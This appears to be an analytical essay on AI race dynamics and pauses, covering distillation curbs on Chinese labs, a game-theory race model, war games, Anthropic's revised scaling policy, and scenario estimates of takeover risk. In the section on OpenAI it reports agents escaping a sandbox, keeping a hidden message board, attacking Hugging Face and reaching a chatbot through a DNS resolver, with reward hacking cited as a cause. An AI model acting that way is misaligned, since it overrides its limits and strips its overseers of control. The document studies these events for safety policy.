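Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have been much stricter about distillation. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models have safeguards such as statistical fingerprints in their text and weaker answers for suspicious accounts. This change is the closest thing so far to an experiment on how much Chinese progress depends on American models.

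The first reports suggest that restricting distillation matters. The Chinese company Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the safeguards were part of the reason. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation became impossible, Parekh writes, citing The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

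Parekh does not say how long this would take. If it took a year, Chinese developers would lose three to six months of progress out of twelve, so distillation would account for 25–50% of their progress. If it took two years, the share would be half that. Chinese companies' total dependence on American work would be higher, because they would still learn from published ideas and from seeing which products succeed.

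There are good reasons for caution. The sources are anonymous, and a company behind schedule may prefer to blame American safeguards. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says it matches models about three to four times its size. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the crackdown began and was unusually close to the frontier, though Moonshot may have collected its training data earlier.

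On November 19, a new US rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much of the delay came from losing the chips and how much from losing the data.

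Better data could distinguish the two. *America First* proposes measuring what share of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models. A developer could do this by training the same model twice, once with the American models' outputs and once without, and comparing the results on private tests. Chinese companies have little reason to publish such a comparison, but outside researchers could run a smaller version with open models. They could also compare companies that lost access to distillation with companies that mainly lost chips.

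Ideas are harder to trace than training data. Researchers could record how long Chinese developers took to match each major advance after an American company revealed it, as with the four months between o1 and R1. They could then compare these with advances that American companies had kept secret. If Chinese developers found those just as quickly, they were probably not relying on American demonstrations, and an American slowdown would not delay them much.

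## Whether a leader would stop

A lead makes AI safer only if the people who hold it are willing to slow down and let it shrink. A leading developer that slows down loses money and influence, and its managers can't be sure that their rivals will stay behind. Game theory, war games and the companies' conduct offer some evidence about what a leader would do.

### A race between unequal teams

In the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, both players start level and have only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which one team can be ahead and each team chooses how careful to be.

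Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

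Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful, so its own safety must be below *s* − *D*. The most it can expect from winning is therefore just under *s* − *D*. Overtaking pays if

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

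If the leader's safety level is above *D*/*e*, the follower has a reason to overtake it. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or total safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.6 without prompting the follower to overtake, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower would overtake, because it would expect a payoff of nearly 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 from overtaking and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from staying behind. With an enmity of 0.3, the same lead is enough for total safety, because the follower would expect 0.7 from letting the leader win and slightly less from overtaking.

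In the model, a team gives up one unit of capability to be completely safe, so a lead of 0.3 covers 30% of that loss. If complete safety took 20 months longer than taking no precautions, a lead of 0.3 would be six months, which is the middle of the AI Futures Project's estimate of the US lead over China. At an enmity of 1, the leader would need a 20-month lead to be completely safe. At lower enmity, a shorter lead is enough, because the follower would rather let a careful team win than take a large risk itself.

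A leader can therefore become safer by extending its lead or by reducing enmity, but measures that extend the lead may also increase enmity. If sabotage raised *D* from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised *e* from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams into joint projects.

The model's race ends with the first powerful AI, so it leaves out the possibility that DeepCent builds a misaligned system a few months later. It also assumes that each team judges the risk correctly, but a real leader who underestimated the danger would have less reason to give up some of its lead to make its AI safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally.

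### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They assume capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds risk when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose lower safety levels.

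The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that can see how far behind it is also knows how much caution it must drop to win. Extra teams add danger mainly by narrowing the gap between the best two, which is half as large on average with five teams as with two. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that drops caution.

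Real developers fall between the second and third rows of the table, because they can test each other's released models but not the internal ones. The result is a reason to be wary of publicizing how capable those internal models are, but not a reason to hide safety practices. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. A developer that plans to use its lead for safety work also needs to know that it is ahead.

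### When one disaster hits everyone

In the 2013 model, the follower hesitates because overtaking a careful leader raises the risk of disaster. This restraint is absent from some later models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the standard theory of investment, in which a company that risks a costly and irreversible mistake should wait. But waiting loses its value if the winner gains a large advantage, and the paper finds that players then race as if the risk did not exist, however large the shared catastrophe would be.

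Suppose that by stopping, a country would give up an advantage worth *A* and lower the chance of a disaster by *d*, and that it would lose *L* in the disaster. The country does better to stop if *dL* is greater than *A*. If its rival would carry on and run the same risk anyway, *d* is zero, and no loss is large enough to make stopping worthwhile. If stopping lowers the chance of disaster by even five percentage points, it is worthwhile when the disaster would be more than 20 times as bad as losing the advantage.

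The decision therefore depends on whether the leader believes its own restraint changes the outcome. It has more reason to believe this if its rival copies its work and would slow down too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies stop only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first.

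*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that developers are most tempted to cut corners when they are losing. This is encouraging if the leader is comfortably ahead, but a leader that pauses until its rival draws level will be under the same pressure when it starts again. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is in this position when it goes ahead with Safer-4, although some of its researchers beg for more time.

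### What happens in war games

The AI Futures Project has run roughly 100 war games about AI, in which states often turn to a shutdown too late. Participants play the US government, China, Europe, the frontier companies, safety researchers and the AI systems themselves. The AI player draws its goals at random from a mix that includes good ones, so the rules don't guarantee a hostile AI.

The results can depend heavily on which government is worried. In one game, the US leadership was much more concerned and competent than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China's leadership was the competent and worried one, and it considered both AI risk and American dominance unacceptable. But China had much less leverage than the US, so the AIs still won easily. These were single games, but they fit the idea that the leading country's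 willingness to stop matters more than the follower's.

Intelligence Rising, an older exercise, began in 2018. Its players represent the US and China or developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build radically transformative AI. The three lead facilitators have published lessons from 43 games, played over about four years and lasting almost 200 hours in total. They found that races were destabilizing, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of their governments. A leading company may therefore resist if its government wants it to slow down, as one does at first in Plan C of *AI 2040*.

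The games can't show how likely a real leader is to stop. The organizers decide how fast AI improves and what each side can do, and nobody loses a job or a fortune by pausing. Players also act as they expect real officials to act, so a late shutdown may partly reflect their belief that governments react slowly. Games are more useful for finding problems that planners have missed, such as a government that wants a shutdown but has no way to carry one out quickly.

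### Anthropic's promise to pause

For two and a half years, Anthropic had a public policy that seemed to commit it to stop. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready.

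The promise always had an exception for rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how it grew. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also urge the US government to regulate.

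Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

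Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement, including that one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. A report by the research organization RAND, for example, described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and probably dependent on help from national security agencies. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

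Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

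Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that a published report admitting high risk will not signal danger as credibly as a pause would have. They also expect some companies to use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

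### When Anthropic would delay now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the company's policy page still listed it as current on December 2. Three of its commitments depend on competitors.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
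| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's and that Anthropic could match it at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

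A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers this threshold crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, so the company may already be near this threshold.

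The first commitment is a written promise that Anthropic will keep delaying until the work is done or its lead is no longer significant, which is roughly what Greenblatt and Clymer ask of a responsible company. But the promise applies only if nobody else is close, and American companies have recently been about zero to two months apart. The second commitment applies only if every close competitor is careful. So one careless rival that is nearly level releases Anthropic from both commitments, even though this is the situation in which the race model predicts the least caution.

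Much also depends on Anthropic's own judgement. The policy does not define a significant lead in months or set a test for a strong argument. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve each risk assessment. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make its own risks less important, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve. An outside reviewer must publish comments if the model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version of the assessment.

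Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if its policy does not require one. Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that if the company came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This condition does not depend on what rivals do, but he did not say what evidence would change the company's mind.

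Other frameworks also make some safeguards depend on what rivals do. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

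Under clauses like these, one careless developer can lead several companies to lower standards they would otherwise have kept. OpenAI's clause limits the damage by requiring the company to stay ahead of the careless developer on safety, but that requires little if the developer has almost no safeguards.

### What OpenAI stopped after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox, a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI discovered the swarm on July 20 and moved to shut it down. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a message board that emerged among the agents and reappeared after a wipe. It examines factors including difficult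 tasks with no safe exit and reward hacking, in which an AI system games the way people score it.

Kahn reports that OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks in late July while it improved its security and monitoring. Other reports describe a narrower pause. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) says the company paused model testing for two weeks, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) refers only to some training. Some of the largest planned training runs were still on hold on August 18, when OpenAI announced new protections for its sandboxes.

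Work on other models had resumed by September 20, when an agent escaped again. OpenAI was testing the agent on an information search without internet access. The agent reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models again. It said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own system).

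*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI had also shifted 5–10% of its computing resources away from training. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company now monitored all training runs, not just released models. By December, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, though it may have done much of the training before the second pause.

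Both times, OpenAI was reacting to an attack or escape that had already happened. A leader that uses up its lead to prevent a takeover has to stop earlier, on evidence as incomplete as the evidence against Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, and for much longer than two weeks.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's delay is closer to what is required by plans in which the leader uses its lead to work on safety. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had put off training its next model for at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

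Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, writes that the six-week delay was to a model's release, and quotes Amodei on two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its systems for detecting misuse were not good enough, and had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a pause in general release.

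| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July 2026 | Training, or only testing in Reuters' account | Two weeks, and longer for some of the largest training runs | Agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | Until it had fixed and tested its controls | An agent had reached the internet again |
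| Anthropic, November 2026 | Training of its next model, general release of new ones and full internal use of one | At least six weeks for the next model | To improve safety and security, with no triggering incident |

Limiting internal use and delaying training address the danger from models inside the company more directly than delaying a release does. Anthropic is also going to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, and the AI Futures Project's example of a similar rule has a nine-month wait.

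Six weeks is a long delay for a company whose American competitors are at most about two months behind. But it is half the time OpenBrain needs to replace Agent-4 with a model it can trust, and a small fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic made this decision nine months after dropping its promise to pause, and OpenAI stopped twice even though its framework allows exceptions in response to rivals. The written policies have therefore been a poor guide to what the companies would do, at least for short delays. A company would lose much more from a longer delay, and no frontier company has tried one.

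### What stopping costs

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced a delay to its next model. But one morning's trading is weak evidence that investors accept such delays. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and investors may have expected a short delay to protect sales by preventing an accident.

Amodei calls the delays costly and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He grants its critics' point that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company also has more power to pull others towards better safety practices. A company that gave up its entire lead would lose some of that influence, so Anthropic's own mission gives it a reason to keep part of its lead. Johnson reads Amodei's essay as a sign that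 Anthropic will not stand by while competitors pass it, and that it hopes to nudge them towards a larger halt.

The staff changes may be harder to reverse than a delay, because a company can restart a training run in a day but would need longer to rebuild a team. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

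### Knowing when to stop and when to restart

A leader willing to stop still has to recognize when to do so. When Anthropic revised its policy in February, it wrote that its danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company then supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

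The threshold for automated AI research has been just as difficult. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one, which it revised in April and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. A company could therefore depend on AI for most of its research without triggering its promise to delay.

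Moving a threshold can be a reasonable response to better understanding, but a company under commercial pressure will accept reasons to raise it more easily than reasons to lower it. Amodei suggests that Congress could let a federal AI centre, rather than the company, decide when a pause is necessary. He prefers pauses tied to missing safeguards over limits on computing power because such pauses reward companies for making their models safer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a broader policy on the speed of research.

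Restarting requires a similar judgement. In August, OpenAI believed that its sandboxes were secure enough to continue testing, and an agent got out about a month later. OpenAI had to find a fault in its network controls, which engineers can inspect and test directly. A leader that paused for alignment would have to decide whether the model itself had become trustworthy, while its rival was catching up.

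## How scenario writers rate these paths

Rating a path to safety means estimating both how likely a government or company is to take it and how likely it is to end well if they do. A deal between the US and China, for example, could be the safest option but so unlikely that most futures that turn out well do not include one. The two estimates are easy to confuse because people call a plan hopeless both when it would probably fail and when nobody would try it.

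### Lifland's comparison

Eli Lifland compares the plans in "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040* whose figures Hamamoto reports. The outcome figures are his own medians, conditional on somebody attempting each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the six authors put on each plan happening.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
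|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | About 2 years (cyber) or 3 (physical) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown under domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burning the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

People could keep control of AI and still end up with a dictatorship or a world war, so avoiding a takeover does not guarantee a great future. By Lifland's figures, 58% of the futures that avoid a takeover are great under a deal, compared with 50–56% under the three middle plans and 40% in a race. In this comparison, a deal therefore helps mainly by making a takeover less likely.

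A scenario needs only a one-month slowdown to count as Plan C, and only two months under domestic regulation to count as C+. A race counts as Plan D if the developers devote at least 1% of their resources to safety, and Lifland calls anything less Plan E. The figures for C and C+ therefore cover some half-hearted slowdowns as well as determined ones.

Lifland gives no figures for Plan S, the shutdown. The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A, but recommends Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse into another race within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime.

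### How likely each path is

All five authors who gave odds consider a race the most likely outcome. Larsen puts it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean each at 30%, Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to slow down alone to reduce the risk.

The table below shows each plan's share of the futures that avoid a takeover, calculated by multiplying the plan's odds of happening by its chance of avoiding a takeover. Both figures are the midpoints of their ranges. No single author holds exactly these views, so the results are only a rough guide.

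| Plan | Middle of the odds | Chance of avoiding takeover | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 72% | 6.5% |
| B | 11.5% | 50% | 5.8% |
| C+ | 16.5% | 45% | 7.4% |
| C | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| D | 37.5% | 25% | 9.4% |

The last column adds up to 35%, and only 6.5 points come from a verified deal, so about four fifths of the futures that avoid a takeover do so without one. Racing is the most dangerous plan, but it contributes more than any other because it is much more likely to happen. The remaining 10.5% of the probability covers everything else, including a shutdown. Even if all of that went to a shutdown as safe as Plan A, international agreements would account for only a third of the futures that avoid a takeover.

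This does not make racing a good idea. A government that could choose between the plans should look only at the third column. The last column matters to people who cannot choose for the whole world, such as a safety researcher deciding which future to prepare for.

Estimates of how likely a plan is to happen probably go out of date fastest. *AI 2040* came out in July 2026, before company leaders called for pacing, before the White House accord and before Anthropic delayed training its next model. That delay of at least six weeks is longer than the month Plan C requires, but it came before AI had taken over the company's research.

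In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives a reason to think a well-timed slowdown is fairly unlikely. Companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' plans, but a company that promises to pause if its rivals do would have to. A company that waits for the last safe moment to use up its lead has a similar problem. Irving would rather see one company pause first, on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company would use up some of its lead early, but it would not have to guess its rivals' intentions before pausing.

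### Where the authors disagree

The six authors of one scenario differ enormously over Plan C.

| Author | Risk of misaligned takeover under Plan C |
|---|---|
| Larsen and Kokotajlo | About 70% |
| Lifland and Dean | About 50% |
| Halstead | About 33% |
| Greenblatt | About 20% |

Lifland's figure here is about 50%, but his comparison implies 60%. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, since the comparison moves slowdowns under domestic regulation into C+. This ten-point difference is larger than the five-point steps between Plans B, C+ and C, so their order in the comparison means very little.

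The authors disagree almost as much about racing. Under somewhat looser assumptions, their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). Their estimates for a verified deal are much closer, at 70–81%. All of them therefore consider a deal safer than a race, by at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt.

The choice between a deal and burning the lead depends even more on whose estimates are used. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 20% if the lead is burned, which leaves an 80% chance of avoiding one, and no author gives Plan A more than 81%. If both figures use the same definitions, a deal would hardly reduce Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk, and the reasons to prefer it would be the danger of war and of concentrated power. Kokotajlo gives burning the lead about a 30% chance of success,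 so by his estimates a deal would add at least 40 percentage points.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses the same letters as *AI 2040* for different plans. Its estimated takeover risk rises from 7% in Plan A, a ten-year international effort, to 75% in Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Nine months later, no *AI 2040* author gave a risk below 19% under a deal. The two versions of Plan A differ too much to show whether Greenblatt had become more pessimistic.

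Greenblatt's 2025 post concludes that people should mostly work on improving its Plans C and D. It strongly emphasizes the staff and leaders of AI companies, who could act under either plan without waiting for a government.

### What drives the gaps

Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Lifland estimates that, compared with a race, burning the lead would add about one month for alignment work, domestic regulation six months, sabotage one to two years, and a deal five years. If alignment takes one extra month of careful work, any of these plans would provide enough time. If it takes three extra years, only a deal would, and if it takes twenty, none of them would. A deal is therefore worth the most to people who think alignment is hard but not extremely hard. People who expect it to be easy see little need for a deal, and people who expect it to take decades want a shutdown.

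The second question is how much AI can speed up safety research. Suppose making superintelligence safe takes 30 months of unaided human research, and a careless rival needs 18 months of unaided human research to build it without the safeguards. The leader has to finish the safety work before the rival builds superintelligence.

| Speed of the leader's safety research | Speed of the rival's capability research | Safety work finished after | Rival arrives after | Safety work done by then |
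|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 30 months | 18 months | 60% |
| 5 times | 5 times | 6 months | 3.6 months | 60% |
| 5 times | 3 times | 6 months | 6 months | 100% |
| 2 times | 5 times | 15 months | 3.6 months | 24% |

A fivefold speed-up on both sides doesn't help the leader finish its safety work in time, because it works five times as fast but has only a fifth as long. In general, if safety needs *S* months of unaided research, the rival needs *R*, and AI multiplies the two speeds by *a* and *b*, the leader finishes in time only if *S*/*a* is no greater than *R*/*b*. When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out.

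The leader therefore needs AI that helps safety research more than it helps the rival. This could happen if the leader has better models, more computing power or a larger share of its staff on safety. But AI could also help the rival more, since capability research often has a score that an AI can try to raise, whereas people may struggle to judge alignment ideas.

Delaying the rival becomes more valuable as research speeds up. In the second row, the leader is 2.4 months short. At five times normal speed, a delay of that length would allow as much research as 12 months of unaided work. This is one of the better arguments for Plans B, C and C+, although it depends on the AI doing good safety work.

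The safety tax also affects the ratings, and its effect depends on whether it is a one-off delay or a lasting slowdown. If a safe design takes four extra months once, a leader six months ahead can still finish first. But if the design also slows all later research, the lead keeps shrinking. At 80% of the rival's speed, the leader would lose its six-month lead in 30 months, and at half speed in 12. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safer model multiplies research speed by 20 instead of 70. A leader that kept such a model while a rival kept the faster one would lose a six-month lead in about eight months.

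People also disagree about the speed of takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect human-level AI very soon but think it will transform the physical world very slowly. To make the disagreement concrete, Cotra supposes that from 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, those fields would make in each calendar year.

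Someone who answers "two" can expect governments and companies to learn from accidents and adjust, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, while someone who answers "fifty" has to rely on whatever safeguards exist at the start. *AI 2040* is closer to the second view. Even in its slowed-down main scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute seriously doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth in one year. If Pethokoukis is right, Lifland may be underestimating how much time the world would have without a deal.

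### What an extra month is worth

Lifland's figures imply a value for each extra month of takeoff, which falls very unevenly across the plans.

| Change of plan | Extra time | Gain in the chance of avoiding takeover | Gain per extra month |
|---|---|---|---|
| From racing to burning the lead | About 5 weeks | 15 points | About 12 points |
| From burning the lead to domestic regulation | About 5 months | 5 points | About 1 point |
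| From domestic regulation to sabotage | 6–18 months | 5 points | 0.3–0.8 points |
| From sabotage to a verified deal | 3–4 years | 22 points | About 0.5 points |

The 15-point gain probably reflects other differences in how a company willing to slow down behaves, since five weeks alone could hardly account for it. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap for Plan C assumes that "a responsible AI company is in the lead" and that its leaders will accept measures that require large sacrifices. Such a company would also put more people and computing power into safety and listen to its safety team. If these differences explain most of the gain, the 40% for Plan C would not apply to a careless company that a government forced to stop for five weeks.

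The small gain from sabotage suggests the same thing. Plan B gives researchers more time than domestic regulation does, but a hostile, secretive project may use that time less well.

Extra research brings diminishing returns too. In Lifland's race, researchers do 200 person-years of safety work and use 500,000 H100-years of computing power for experiments, compared with a million person-years and 100 billion H100-years under the deal. So 5,000 times as much labour and 200,000 times as much computing power accompany a rise from 25% to 72%. That is less than four percentage points for each doubling of labour, even if labour accounts for the whole improvement.

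Kokotajlo thinks that making a system safe would delay a careful company by more than three months. He and his co-authors think a few months is too little time for this work, partly because they expect the safety teams to be understaffed, hurried and overconfident. Another reason is how quickly software research accelerates in the timeline for Plan D in *AI 2040*. In early 2030, AI that can automate coding makes this research five times faster. The speedup reaches 25 times by the middle of the year, between 250 and 2,000 times by the end of it, and 10,000 times when superintelligence arrives in early 2031.

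If the leader pauses for three months when the multiplier is 25, researchers will get to know that model, but two or three very different generations will follow within months, and the lessons may not apply to those. Kokotajlo expects developers to need several halts on the way to superintelligence. With a three-month lead, three halts could last only a month each, including any retraining.

The best reply is that people need only one AI trustworthy enough to continue the safety research, as in Greenblatt's plan for a company acting alone. They do not have to solve alignment for all these generations themselves. If AI speeds up the work twentyfold, three months are equivalent to five years of unaided research. The leader could also stop when its models are most useful. Scott Alexander's argument for waiting until the last moment is that researchers could then work with AI systems on the brink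 of superintelligence.

Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time. He writes that until about 2023, people in AI safety mostly expected to depend on a plan like this, because they thought a global pause was very unlikely. After ChatGPT made the public more aware of AI, many of them began to favour a pause. Alexander supports this shift but thinks it has gone too far. He objects to what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that a safety-minded company should stop and its employees should quit even if everyone else carries on. That would leave the lead to companies that would not use it for safety.

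In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin argues that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as acceleration, because the good companies have to build dangerous AI as quickly as possible to gain a lead they can use later. The plan puts pressure on everyone else now, he says, though its supposed benefit comes only at the end. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), thinks that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. But he adds that his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they first appear, since both want a global pause.

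The leading developer may also have very little time to pause before rivals catch up. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is already following such a plan. In CA23's view, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, will then pause to work on alignment, and will finally gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from other projects. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month for the pause, which would be too short even for Lifland's minimal version of Plan C unless other leading companies also paused.

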